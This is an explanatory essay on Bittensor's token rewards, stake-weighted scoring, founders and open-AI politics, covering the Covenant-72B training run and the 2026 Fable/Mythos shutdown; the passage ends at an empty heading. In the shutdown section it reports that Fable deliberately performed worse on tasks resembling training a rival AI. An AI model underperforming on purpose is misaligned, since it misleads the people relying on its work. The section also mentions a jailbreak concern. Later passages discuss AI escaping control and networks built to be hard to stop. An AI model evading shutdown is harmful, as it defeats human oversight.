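# Bittensor's case for open, permissionless and censorship-resistant AI

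## What Bittensor is and who speaks for it

Bittensor is a computer network that pays people around the world in its own cryptocurrency, TAO, for work on artificial intelligence. The work includes running language models, generating images, predicting how proteins fold and collecting data. A blockchain, which is a ledger shared by many computers, records who takes part and what they earn. The network's code caps the supply of TAO at 21 million coins, the same limit as Bitcoin's. Jacob Steeves and Ala Shaabana founded the project, and a non-profit, the Opentensor Foundation, long maintained its core software.

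Steeves, the foundation and many of Bittensor's users also make a political argument that AI should belong to everyone who contributes to it, and that no company or state should be able to control it or switch it off. They offer the network as a working example.

The sums are modest by the standards of the AI industry. Maymin (2026), in *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets*, counted 128 active markets on the network in March 2026. He put TAO's total market value at $3.4 billion and the value of new tokens at about $1.2 million a day.

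### How the network pays for work

Each of those markets is a "subnet" with its own AI task and its own rules, which the subnet's owner writes. Miners do the task, and validators test the miners and score their output. In a subnet for text, a validator might send prompts to the miners, grade the replies with a language model, and report the grades to the blockchain. By default, the blockchain combines the validators' grades and pays everyone about every 72 minutes. Token holders who don't want to run machines can commit, or "stake", their tokens to a validator they trust and earn a share of its income.

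Until October 2026, the standard split of a subnet's rewards was 41% to miners, 41% to validators and the people who stake with them, and 18% to the owner. An upgrade that month made this split a default that owners can change within limits. Bittensor's official upgrade log, *Releases*, lists these limits: at least 33% for miners, at most 50% for validators and at most 33% for the owner. Under the default, 59% of the rewards go to the validators who judge the work, the people who stake with them and the subnet's owner. Lui and Sun (2025), comparing the two systems in *Bittensor Protocol*, point out that Bitcoin pays its whole block subsidy to miners.

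On 13 February 2025, the network changed how it divides rewards among subnets. Before then, the 64 largest validators settled each subnet's share among themselves. Since then, every subnet has had its own token, which people buy with TAO, and the rewards have depended on the market in those tokens. Miners and validators receive their pay in the subnet's token and can exchange it for TAO. The formula first used token prices, then from November 2025 the net flow of TAO into each subnet, and since July 2026, according to *The V431 Upgrade* (Arbos, 2026), a moving average of the price. Bittensor's official documentation page *Emissions* describes a further filter that sharply reduces the rewards of subnets whose share falls well below that of the 32nd-ranked subnet.

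Maymin describes a feedback loop in the first two of these formulas: subnets that attract more capital receive more new TAO, which helps them attract more capital. A token's price reflects the forecasts of people with money at risk, so it may well track how good a subnet's AI is, but the formula doesn't measure that directly.

### How stake decides a score

Grading AI work takes judgement, so honest validators will disagree, and a dishonest one might give absurdly high marks to a miner it secretly owns. Bittensor deals with both problems through a rule known as Yuma Consensus, which weights each validator by stake and cuts back scores that too little stake supports. The documentation page on the rule's main setting, Bittensor's *kappa*, gives the exact definition. For each miner there is a ceiling: the highest score such that validators with at least half of the active stake gave that score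 or a higher one. If Sᵢ is the share of stake behind validator i, and Wᵢⱼ is the score that validator i gives miner j, then

ceiling for miner j = the largest w for which Σ Sᵢ ≥ 0.5, adding up only the validators with Wᵢⱼ ≥ w.

Scores above the ceiling drop to it. Scores below it stay where they are. Suppose three validators disagree about one miner:

| Validator | Share of stake | Score given | Score that counts |
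|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| B | 25% | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| C | 15% | 0.6 | 0.2 |

A score of 0.6 has the support of B and C, who together hold 40% of the stake. No score above 0.2 has the support of half the stake. At 0.2, all three validators count as supporters, because B and C gave at least that much. The ceiling is therefore 0.2, and the miner's stake-weighted total falls from 0.36 to 0.20. A median that counted each validator equally would have been 0.6, because two of the three gave that score.

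If A instead gives 0.6 and the other two each give 0.2, the ceiling rises to 0.6 because A alone holds more than half the stake, and no score changes. The two low scores still pull the total down to 0.44, since the rule trims high scores but does not raise low ones.

Setting the ceiling on a miner's score takes half the stake, held by one validator or several together, so being the largest validator is not enough. In a worked example on the *Emissions* page, validators with 40%, 35% and 25% of the stake give a miner 0.60, 0.20 and 0.10. The ceiling is 0.20, so the largest validator's score is cut from 0.60 to 0.20.

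Validators with a minority of the stake therefore gain nothing by inflating a friend's scores. According to Bittensor's developer guide, neither the miner nor the validator earns anything on the part of a score that the rule cuts away. The rule does not protect against a majority, and Bittensor itself describes the mechanism as resilient only if honest validators hold most of the stake. In the table, A could be scoring a good miner too low, and B and C would have no remedy.

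So it matters how many people it takes to make up half the stake. Lui and Sun collected daily records from all 64 subnets then active, from March 2023 to 12 February 2025. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held about 90% of the stake. Most wallets belonged to miners, who don't need much stake, so the figure for validators alone, 66%, is fairer. Lui and Sun also found that miners' rewards correlated much more strongly with stake (roughly 0.5 to 0.8) than with performance (0.1 to 0.3). But their performance measure was itself derived from validators' scores, so this is weaker evidence about the quality of the AI than it looks. The data end the day before token markets began to determine how rewards were divided among subnets.

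The upgrade log also lists a future option for subnets, "Null Consensus", under which the validator with the most stake would determine miners' rewards. A subnet that chose it would apparently no longer use the half-of-stake test.

### The founders and their foundation

Steeves, who goes by "Const" online, is a former Google engineer. *Bittensor, the AI-linked cryptocurrency founded by a former Google engineer, just halved* (Weiss, 2025) dates the project's founding to 2019. Maymin traces the protocol to a 2020 paper under the name Rao, which Steeves and co-authors developed further in 2022. The network went live in 2021. The Grid's *Opentensor Foundation*, an entry in a directory of blockchain organizations, dates the foundation to 18 May 2021. A slide deck from the Opentensor Foundation (2023) names Steeves and Shaabana as the founders.

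Steeves was the foundation's chief executive until February 2026. In *Const Follows the Satoshi Arc, Steps Down as CEO of OpenTensor Foundation*, The TAO Daily, a community news site, likened his resignation to the exit of Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor. Unlike Nakamoto, who vanished, Steeves said he would go on writing code for the blockchain, joining the same calls and proposing changes, "just not with the same legal authority (and that's important)".

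The foundation itself has been winding down since. On 2 April 2026 it handed nine code repositories, among them the main tools for using the network, to a new organization, Latent 11. That account comes from BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's Two-Front Governance Crisis* (2026), a post on the blog of a blockchain services firm. In May, Steeves presented a plan for passing on the foundation's remaining functions before it formally dissolves. According to The TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor's Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet*, its teams were already moving to other companies, and Canadian lawyers had told Steeves that a chief executive's wish to dissolve his own company was legally unusual. (Why the site still had him speaking as one, three months after he resigned, is unclear.)

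There appears to be no public report that the dissolution has gone through. The Grid still listed the foundation as active in July 2026. That month, Bittensor's *Governance*, part of the official documentation, still assigned the power to make privileged changes to the blockchain to three keys belonging to the foundation. The blockchain's code was hosted on GitHub under an account named RaoFoundation, which shows no public members. It is safest to say that the foundation has given away much of its work and staff but probably still exists in law.

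### The Charter and the essay

Two short, undated texts set out the ideas behind the network. One is *The Bittensor Delegates Charter*, the Opentensor Foundation's statement of principles for delegates, who are validators that accept other people's stake. It makes five commitments.

The first commitment is to keep AI from being "totally controlled or regulated" by governments, powerful corporations or the signatories themselves, because they consider centralization the greatest danger AI poses. The second is to oppose harmful uses of AI and work against the spread of harmful content, while distributing control over decisions about what counts as harmful as widely as they can. These two promises could conflict, since the signatories may disagree with what others decide. The third is open ownership, the idea that contributors should gain a real share of control. The fourth is to publish all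 the signatories' Bittensor software as open source. The last is transparency, including public explanations of how they vote and why they direct rewards as they do. The *Governance* page reports that the network has no on-chain voting, so the promise to explain votes has little to apply to at present.

The Charter's signatories are the Opentensor Foundation and unnamed "other entities" that share its vision. A list of validators from Taostats, a data service for the network, includes the foundation, the investment firm Polychain and a Bittensor podcast. The list gives an idea of who runs validators, but not of who signed the Charter. The Charter opens with the disclaimer that "Bittensor itself cannot have a charter." On this view, the network is a mechanism for adding up its participants' preferences, and the document represents only people who use the network. It binds only its signatories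 and sets no penalty for breaking it. Validators can earn rewards without publishing or explaining anything.

The other text is *Bittensor Paradigm*, an essay by Steeves (Const). He argues that Bitcoin was two inventions, a currency and an open market for computing power. The market has no computers or employees of its own. Its software defines how to check the work and pays whoever does it, so people across the world compete to find cheaper chips and electricity. Steeves claims that this competition has given Bitcoin more than a thousand times Google's computing power. He proposes using the same mechanism to produce something useful. He describes Bittensor as a language for writing such markets, including ones for storage, data and computing, with each feeding the next until the whole produces intelligence.

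This is a persuasive account of how to attract hardware. The comparison with Google proves less than Steeves wants, because Bitcoin's machines compute only one kind of number, which he himself calls unusable for any real problem. The analogy is weakest in how work gets checked. Any computer can verify a Bitcoin miner's result with one quick calculation that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, but there is no such test for a good answer to a question. Steeves sees the difficulty and presents Yuma Consensus as the way to agree on "probabilistic truths" like intelligence. But Yuma Consensus relies on judges and weights them by wealth, and Bitcoin's method of checking work needs neither.

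### Whose words, and whose money

It is easy to mistake one speaker for another in this literature. The documentation, the upgrade log and the foundation's publications are official texts. Steeves's essay and his remarks on X or in community calls are his own, and since February 2026 he has had no office to speak from. Then there are the investors, podcasters and news sites around the network, who often state the case more boldly than either. The official website mixes them together. Bittensor's site hosts *The Bittensor Standard*, a community essay in praise of Bitcoin's market design, and Lui and Sun quote a passage that appears word for word in Steeves's essay as coming from Bittensor's "whitepaper". (Their quotation does at least show that the passage existed by 2025.)

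Many of these speakers own TAO and gain if the argument brings in buyers. Steeves counts himself among the holders. In April 2026 Covenant AI, a major subnet developer, accused him of abusing his power over the network. *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (The Block, 2026) reports that he denied this. He wrote in a reply quoted by BlockEden.xyz (2026): "I don't have any privilege beyond what normal TAO holders have." The foundation's 2023 slide deck listed institutions that had bought TAO and described the token's potential value as "limited only by the imagination of businesses" using AI. *VCs are pouring hundreds of millions of dollars into Bittensor* (Schwartz, 2024) covers the venture capital behind the project. TAO Synergies (2026), a Nasdaq-listed company built around the token, announced in July that it had appointed Mark Jeffrey, an author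 and Bittensor investor, as an adviser.

Holders' financial interest in the token is a reason to look for outside evidence when they describe how large, open or decentralized the network is. It doesn't make their argument about power wrong, and someone who sincerely believed that argument might well buy the token. Fully disinterested evidence is scarce, however. Lui and Sun work for FLock.io, which runs its own decentralized AI platform, and Maymin discloses that he co-owns Djinn, a project on Bittensor.

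## The argument against concentrated control of AI

Steeves and the Opentensor Foundation have made their case against concentrated control of AI in parts, over several years and to different audiences. Together, the parts form an argument with five steps.

1. AI confers exceptional power. In the Charter, the Opentensor Foundation and its co-signatories call it the most powerful technology humanity has yet created.
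2. Concentrated control is the greatest danger AI poses. The signatories say so outright, and they expect abuse to follow from it.
3. Nobody can reliably pick out the few who could be trusted with that power, so society should level it. Steeves argued this in a 2024 interview, FOX Business' *Ex-Google employee launches open-sourced AI protocol to challenge tech giants*.
4. Government licensing would entrench the leading companies without solving the problem. This comes from the same interview.
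5. An open market can build AI good enough to matter. "Decentralized AI will Lap Centralized AI" is the heading of a slide in the 2023 presentation by Bittensor (2023), which the Oklahoma Senate's website hosts.

A lot rests on the last step. Without it, the first four describe a danger and offer no way out.

Steeves objects to closed labs largely because of who can invest in them. He told FOX Business that AI tends to produce companies worth more than a trillion dollars, and that OpenAI was raising money for one in a closed round among people connected with Microsoft. He said an "elite group" would end up controlling AI, and that this kind of power can corrupt.

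The 2023 presentation makes a different complaint. It compares OpenAI to AOL, which in the 1990s charged $19.95 a month for internet access, acted as a gatekeeper to information and shrank quickly once broadband arrived. OpenAI charged $19.99 for GPT-4 and was already having outages. The two complaints are hard to reconcile, since a company bound to decline as AOL did is unlikely to threaten the human race. So far, events fit the first complaint better than the forecast of decline. By July 2026 OpenAI and its rival Anthropic were racing to list their shares, and investors had valued Anthropic at $965 billion, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

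Steeves's language has since become darker. The description of his August 2026 podcast appearance, This Week in Startups' *Can a Blockchain Actually Beat OpenAI?*, lists "neo-intelligence fascism" among the topics but doesn't define it. A remark from June may explain the phrase, though this is only a guess. TAO Daily's *Const Took the Stage at Proof of Talk*, which paraphrases a conversation between Steeves and Mark Jeffrey, includes a warning that corporations, financial centers and governments will form alliances and enforce a single worldview through AI models.

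### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The government had not demanded a general shutdown, but Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to be sure of complying, according to CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the order came from the Commerce Department (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026).

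The letter gave no details of the security concern. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it understood the government to be worried about a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards. The technique amounted to asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same without a jailbreak. In late June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again, and on 1 July Fable became available to everyone again.

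People who had spent years building AI on blockchains saw the order as support for their argument. "Their access to AI is at will," said Jake Brukhman of the investment firm CoinFund, in The Defiant's *Fable's Shutdown Hands Crypto Its Case for Decentralized AI*. Illia Polosukhin, co-founder of the NEAR blockchain, called the order a precedent for banning any American internet product on a whim. The asset manager Grayscale pointed its clients to Bittensor as an open alternative, but it also had its own product to promote. Its *Bittensor on the Eve of the First Halving* reports that the firm had filed to register a Bittensor trust. TAO rose by as much as 30% within 12 hours and by about 39% over several days, then lost most of the gain. By 18 June it was up 11% on the week.

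They were right about dependence. One letter to one company took a product away from what Anthropic described as hundreds of millions of customers, who had no say. The settlement arguably left the government with more influence than before. According to Bove, Anthropic promised to give federal authorities its frontier models for testing before release and to assign research teams to the government's priorities. Fable's safeguards had also given its maker a less visible kind of control. The Defiant reports that the model deliberately performed worse on tasks that looked like training a rival AI, which is a fair example of how a company can protect its lead in AI.

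None of this shows that concentration is the greatest risk. The interruption lasted nineteen days, and Anthropic's other models and those of its competitors kept working throughout. A customer worried about a repeat could keep accounts with two suppliers, which is much easier than rebuilding the industry on a blockchain. A decentralized network could not have kept Fable running, because Anthropic had never released the weights. If the government had been right about the danger, the power to withdraw the model would have been worth having. Anthropic itself holds that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in law, but it objected that this order did not meet that standard.

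In the months before the order, the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Anthropic could act as a check on the state only because it controlled its models, which also complicates the argument against concentrated control. The episode supports having several independent centers of power, but a few competing labs under decent laws might provide those as well as an open network would.

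### Trusting nobody, and trusting everybody

Asked in effect who should hold such power, Steeves told FOX Business that "humans are all potentially very dangerous, so we need to level the playing field." But if anyone might be dangerous, levelling access also gives the technology to dangerous people.

Suppose each holder of a dangerous capability has an independent chance p of misusing it. With n holders, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is one in a thousand, five holders give a risk of about 0.5%, and ten thousand holders make misuse all but certain. This calculation omits Steeves's concern that a monopolist who misuses AI may not meet the resistance that a misuser would meet in a world where everybody has it. The case for wide access then depends on whether other people with the same tool can stop or repair the harm. They often can if the harm is propaganda or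 unfair pricing, but they probably can't if it is a pandemic, or not in time.

There is still a serious case for worrying about the monopolist first. Rulers have always needed soldiers, police and officials, who could refuse an order. An AI that did their work and obeyed a small group would remove that obstacle, and the group's hold on power might be permanent. This argument is much stronger than the one about subscription prices, and it applies to governments as much as to companies. It is also compatible with keeping the most dangerous capabilities away from the general public.

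Hacking is currently the hardest case for advocates of open AI. Haseeb Qureshi, whose firm Dragonfly invests in crypto, told The Defiant that cheap, ungated frontier AI would give everyone, including hostile states, offensive cyber capability. "This thing is basically a bazooka," he said. "I don't want North Korea to have Mythos." The article also reports a record month of about 30 crypto hacks in April 2026, with losses above $600 million, though it gives no evidence that AI was behind them. Anthropic, which developed Mythos, gave it only to selected companies out of a similar worry that it might help hackers.

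The advocates' best reply is that defenders get the same tools. Mark Zuckerberg made this argument in an August 2026 essay, which the hosts of This Week in Startups read from in *Zuck's AI manifesto is a data center PR masterclass* (2026). He expects widely available AI to make software more secure "over time", and definitively so once AI can verify most of the world's code. To prevent biological weapons, he would focus on controlling physical materials, which he thinks is easier than controlling knowledge. That is sensible, but governments already restrict many hazardous substances, and cyberattacks don't require any. He may well be right about software security in the long run, but his argument barely covers the years before the world has repaired its code, when attackers need only one flaw and defenders have to install every fix. Jason Calacanis, one of the hosts, admired the essay but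 noted that it suited a company trying to catch up: "When you're behind you go open. When you're ahead you go closed."

Steeves doesn't fully apply his distrust of control by a few people to Bittensor. In June 2026 he wrote that he still decides the network's direction with a small group of trusted engineers, because AI moves too fast for democratic decisions. According to TAO Daily's summary of the essay, *Const Unveils Bittensor’s Roadmap to a 1,000-Year Intelligence Federation*, he expects to give up this control within about eighteen months. He cites Bitcoin as a precedent, since Nakamoto ran it for its first two and a half years. This may be a sound way to build software, but a closed lab could use the same reasoning to argue that a capable few should hold power until the system is ready for it to be shared.

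### When the danger is the AI itself

Besides the dangers of people using AI, the Charter acknowledges "long term existential risk to the human race", which would include AI systems that escape human control. It again proposes decentralization as the remedy, but the case for it is much weaker here. If a system pursues goals that none of its makers wanted, someone has to notice and be able to stop it, and wide ownership doesn't obviously help with either.

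Decentralizing AI could make it harder to stop. Developers have mostly trained large models in single data centers full of linked chips. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes these data centers as an attractive means of governing AI, because authorities can easily detect them and few organizations own them. Training spread over the internet would make this kind of governance less effective. Steeves told FOX Business that Bittensor, being open and anonymous, would be "one of the hardest things to stop." That helps against censors, but it is a serious fault when an engineer has found something wrong and is trying to stop the system.

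Bittensor's 2023 presentation adds that the network measures only outputs, regardless of which models produce them. A subnet's owner could write safety tests into the scoring rules, but the design doesn't require this. In talks at Imperial College London and Cambridge in 2026, Steeves described an ideal feedback loop in which AI judges steer the development of code, companies and whole economies. In *5 Lessons from Const on Campus*, a sympathetic account, macrozack writes that such loops generate "unstoppable development", much as people who worry about loss of control would describe what they fear.

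Advocates respond that many different systems, monitoring and competing with one another, might keep any single one from taking over, and that a hidden defect in one dominant model would affect all its users at once. This response assumes that the systems fail independently, but models that learn from similar data by similar methods may share the same faults, whoever owns them. It also assumes that competition rewards caution, and there is no particular reason to expect that in a market that pays for measured performance.

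### Licensing and the incumbents

In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was among the technology leaders calling for federal licenses to develop advanced AI. Steeves called the idea anticompetitive. He expected it to create a "walled garden" for the large companies, reward the officials who wrote the rules and stop open-source developers from improving the technology. The Bittensor presentation also addresses motive, noting that Altman wanted future models regulated but said existing ones, including his own, weren't dangerous.

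Events partly support the worry about incumbents. After the June shutdown, Anthropic said it would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common way to score and respond to jailbreaks, which it hoped would become the basis of rules for the whole industry. The largest companies may end up drafting the standards that small developers must meet. But the shutdown happened without any licensing law. The government used export controls, gave no detailed reasons and reversed itself within three weeks. A license with published criteria and a right of appeal would have given Anthropic's customers more protection than they had.

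Steeves offers less support for his other claim, that licensing wouldn't solve the problem. He agrees with those who think Congress can't effectively regulate AI, but told FOX Business that "they might try anyway" and do great damage. Regulation could be both ineffective and harmful if it burdened law-abiding firms and missed everyone else. He conceded that a licensing law might shut down his own operation, since he and his co-founder are publicly known. But the law could require licenses only for the largest training runs. That would exempt most open-source work and still cover the models that cause the most concern, as long as training them takes enormous data centers.

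### What Covenant-72B demonstrated

Bittensor has one substantial result on the partly technical question of whether an open network can train a competitive model. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), which appeared in March, describes a language model with 72 billion parameters that strangers trained together over ordinary internet connections, without needing anyone's approval to join. The work ran on Bittensor's Subnet 3, and most of the team belonged to Covenant AI, which left the network a month after the paper appeared.

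The main obstacle is bandwidth. In a data center, chips exchange updates after every training step, and home or office connections are far too slow for that. In Covenant-72B each participant instead took a full copy of the model and trained it alone for 30 steps, or about 20 minutes, on an assigned portion of the data. It then worked out how far its copy had moved and sent a heavily compressed version of the difference. If θ is the shared model, θᵣ the participant's copy after its 30 steps, and e what it left out of earlier messages, then

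change: Δ = θ − θᵣ

message: m = Q(Top-k(0.95e + Δ))

remainder carried forward: 0.95e + Δ − m

Top-k keeps the 64 largest values in each block of 4,096, and Q rounds each one to two bits. The remainder carries over to the next round, so small changes add up until they are large enough to send. Every participant then averages the selected messages and applies the result to the shared model. The compression cut traffic more than 146-fold. Each round needed only about 70 seconds of communication, so the chips were busy roughly 94.5% of the time.

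The other obstacle is cheating, since anyone could join and the network paid for contributions. A validator measured how much each participant's update reduced the model's error on small samples of data. An update that helped more on random data than on the participant's own portion earned a negative score, because this suggested that the participant had copied someone else's work. The system also scaled down unusually large updates so that no one could dominate the average. At least 70 participants contributed over the run, but the system accepted at most 20 of them in each round and used 16.9 on average.

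The finished model was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. Lidin and colleagues compared it with two models from conventional data centers, LLM360's K2 and Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, and with INTELLECT-1, an earlier model that approved participants trained over the internet. The scores are the percentages of questions each model answered correctly without being shown worked examples. The compute figures are estimates that assume the usual six operations per parameter per token.

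| | Covenant-72B | K2 (65B) | LLaMA-2-70B | INTELLECT-1 (10B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (operations) | 4.8 × 10²³ | 5.5 × 10²³ | 8.4 × 10²³ | 0.6 × 10²³ |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 | 32.7 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 | 44.8 |
| ARC-Easy (science) | 80.9 | 76.0 | 79.6 | 71.8 |
| HellaSwag (completing passages) | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 | 70.3 |
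| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 | 63.3 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 81.6 | 82.5 | 82.6 | 77.4 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 44.0 | 48.0 | 49.4 | 43.8 |

Covenant-72B beat K2 on three of the seven tests and LLaMA-2-70B on two, with less compute than either. After further training for conversation, it scored higher than both on instruction following and competition mathematics, but lower than K2 on school-level word problems (63.9% against 79.0%). The models had different training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training over the internet, but it shows that the method doesn't ruin a model of this size, which was uncertain beforehand. Covenant AI released the weights, so others can check the scores.

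Covenant-72B is much weaker as evidence that an open market can rival the closed labs. In 2026 it roughly equalled LLaMA-2-70B, a model from 2023. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimated that frontier training compute had grown four- to fivefold every year from 2010 to 2024, and that runs might reach 2 × 10²⁸ operations in about three years, some 40,000 times Covenant-72B's total. That figure was a projection rather than a measurement of any model now in use, so the actual gap in March 2026 was probably smaller.

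Covenant AI expected at least twenty participants with eight Nvidia B200 chips each, which together would draw roughly 0.3 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* puts xAI's Memphis data center at 350 megawatts, with plans for 1,500. A thousand times as many participants would only match the smaller figure, and each would need a server far beyond a hobbyist's budget.

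### Can the gap close?

Steeves gave Covenant AI full credit for drawing attention to Bittensor. "I am not concerned about the scale difference here," he told TAO Outsider in March, in *OUTsider INsights #10*. He expects progress to become exponential once subnets reward exactly the right work. At the Proof of Talk event in June, he predicted that bureaucracy would hold large companies back as AI speeds everything else up, but neither prediction explains where the chips would come from.

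Pluralis, a startup that works on decentralized training, argues in *Decentralized Training Looms* that the approach faces no core technical barrier. Covenant-72B makes that more believable, at least for models up to its size. The economic barriers look worse. Qureshi told The Defiant that coordinating scattered machines still takes a lot of bandwidth, and that the labs have expensive datasets that a crowd can't match. Jesus Rodriguez, who founded the crypto data firm Sentora, said in the same article that "the gap with decentralized models has widened and not shortened" as the labs improved every stage of training. He said this in June, three months after the Covenant-72B paper, and as someone who works in crypto he had no obvious reason to talk the sector down.

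Better methods for training over slow connections won't necessarily favor volunteers, because a company with several data centers can use them to link its own sites. Epoch AI sketches a single 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart. The same research that let strangers train Covenant-72B could therefore help the largest companies use more power than any one grid can supply.

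Some of Bittensor's supporters now defend a more modest goal. macrozack writes that the point is to give ordinary people a stake in AI, not to beat the closed labs on any single benchmark. This goal is more plausible, but it gives up much of the original argument, because a stake in a weaker system does little to limit whoever controls the stronger one. Qureshi thinks crypto could instead let people run existing open-weight models cheaply and privately. That would have given Fable's customers a fallback in June. Brukhman says the best open-weight models, which come from Chinese labs, are within a few percentage points of the frontier on public benchmarks. But the companies that train these models are centralized and can stop releasing them.

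## Open source, open weights and open ownership

Steeves wants contributors to own and control AI together, and he thinks publishing the code achieves too little without that. "Open AI" can mean at least four things, and a project may offer any one of them without the others.

| What is open | What an outsider gains | What an outsider may still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Code | The right to inspect, copy and change the software | A trained model, and the hardware to train one |
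| Weights | A model to run and adapt, which nobody can take back | The means to rebuild it, and a say in the next one |
| Access to a service | The use of a model without owning any hardware | Protection if the provider changes or stops it |
| Ownership and control | A share of the gains and, in principle, of the decisions | The code and the weights |

Of these three terms, only "open source" has an agreed definition. The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit, has long held that anyone must be free to use, study, modify and share open-source software for any purpose. It extended the standard to AI in 2024, as Tech Policy Press' *‘Open-Washing’ Is Everywhere in AI. Four Criteria Cut Through It* explains. To qualify, a developer must publish the complete training code and describe the training data well enough for others to recreate the system. Most companies that release weights don't meet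 these requirements.

### Paying the contributors

Steeves was using the phrase "open ownership" by October 2023. According to the episode notes in Metacast's *Jake Steeves, Founder of Bittensor* (2023), he thought it would end the business model of Y Combinator, which buys early stakes in startups. In his essay, Const writes that open-source developers give away code, but "in open ownership we give the control away". Anyone can contribute, contributors earn TAO, and a newcomer can own the network the same way he does. He expects the system most open to contribution and control to attract the most innovation.

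In a March 2026 podcast, he said more bluntly that open source was necessary but insufficient, and that people who own no part of AI have no voice in its direction and no share in its proceeds. TAO Daily's *Const on Building the “Monetary Computer” for AI* summarizes the podcast. He called the combination of open code and ownership recorded on a blockchain "openership". He discussed the distinction again in his August interview on This Week in Startups.

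Altucher, a Bittensor promoter, argues in *The Weirdest Crypto Bet I've Ever Made* that open source solved innovation but "never solved compensation", so volunteers burn out while corporations profit from their work. Bittensor pays contributors. The argument is stronger for AI than for ordinary software, because a programmer can write useful code on an old laptop, whereas each participant in Covenant-72B needed a server with eight of Nvidia's best chips, which few people would lend for free.

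The argument is less convincing as history. *The Arguments Against Open Source AI are Very Bad* (Bedor, 2026) points out that all proprietary software, including frontier models, depends on open-source code. Many companies pay engineers to maintain the code they depend on. This leaves many useful projects unfunded, but it has kept much shared software maintained for decades without a token.

Bittensor's payments also come mainly from new coins. *Whose hard cap is actually in the code* (2026), an article in the decentralized AI newsletter Own Your Mind, whose publisher holds several rival tokens, estimated in August that outside demand covered at most 6.4% of the value of newly issued TAO, even counting every subnet's self-reported revenue. Miners who sell their earnings therefore depend on investors to buy them. Closed labs spend investors' money too, but Bittensor's subsidy shrinks on a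 schedule. The first halving, in December 2025, cut issuance from 1 TAO to 0.5 every 12 seconds, so customers or a higher token price must eventually make up the difference.

The money also doesn't always reach the people doing the work. *State of Bittensor* (Gaspar, 2026) reports that on 16 April 2026, 67 of the 128 subnets were burning, or destroying, at least 99% of the rewards meant for miners, while only 20 burned none. Subnet owners had a reason to do this under the formula then in force, because miners tend to sell what they earn and those sales reduced a subnet's share of new TAO. The formula changed in July, and the figures may have changed with it. But in April, miners in about half the subnets could acquire little or no ownership through their work. Gaspar has an interest in Bittensor's success, so his figures are more believable when they reflect badly on it.

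### Four cases

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, is a clear example of open weights without shared control. Willison (2026), in *The Open Weight Revolution with Simon Willison*, describes it as showing that open-weight models can match the closed frontier. People who download it can keep using it whatever Moonshot or a government later decides, but they have no say in what Moonshot trains next or whether it releases the result. By Steeves's standard this is a gift from a company, though a model this good probably reduces dependence on closed labs more than a share in a weaker one would.

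Pluralis, a decentralized-training startup, proposes nearly the reverse. In its design, contributors receive shares in a model in proportion to the computing they provide, and the network splits the model among their machines so that no participant ever holds all the weights. This deliberately prevents anyone from downloading the model, because if people could get it for free, few would pay the network to use it and the shares would be worth little.

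It is difficult to combine open weights with valuable ownership, because anyone can get the model free. Bittensor avoids this difficulty only because TAO isn't a claim on any particular model. When Covenant AI published the weights of Covenant-72B, holders of Subnet 3's token got no benefit from the model that wasn't free to everyone else.

A subnet can also be open to every miner while letting miners keep their methods secret. Subnet 8, which the company Taoshi launched as the Proprietary Trading Network, rewards miners for profitable trading signals. Miners submit their trades but keep their models private. This fits Steeves's essay, which describes a network that defines what it will reward and leaves the method to the miners. It is harder to reconcile with the Delegates Charter, whose signatories are "totally committed" to open-source development of all their Bittensor work, explicitly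 including mining. A signatory who mined with a private trading model would be breaking that promise. Other miners never made it, and they have good reason not to, since rivals could copy any winning method they published. The network doesn't require miners to publish their methods, though a subnet's owner can.

Covenant AI's departure in April 2026 tested shared ownership more severely. According to Gaspar, the company sold all its subnet tokens as it left, and the prices of its three subnets fell by as much as 40% almost at once. The other holders took a loss, and their tokens gave them no power to stop the sale or replace the team. But the published code remained available after the founders left, and other people were soon using Subnet 3 to train a new billion-parameter model.

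Part of the problem was already known in September 2025, when Alea Research (2025), which tracks governance proposals, listed one to let several people co-own a subnet. At the time, Bittensor registered each subnet to a single on-chain owner and had no built-in way to divide ownership. Steeves responded to Covenant AI's exit with a token-locking scheme. Own Your Mind reports that since 14 August an account needs 18% of a subnet's locked stake before it can attempt a takeover. The scheme's voting part was still switched off. Control of a subnet may now pass from one large holder to another, which gives some protection against an owner who leaves but doesn't make control collective.

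The same gap exists for the network as a whole. Own Your Mind found no voting body in the blockchain's code, only a single administrator key for privileged operations. In the March podcast, Steeves compared TAO to the US dollar, which draws value from the economy that uses it. The comparison also fits TAO's governance, since owning dollars doesn't give anyone a vote at the Federal Reserve.

### Commons or market

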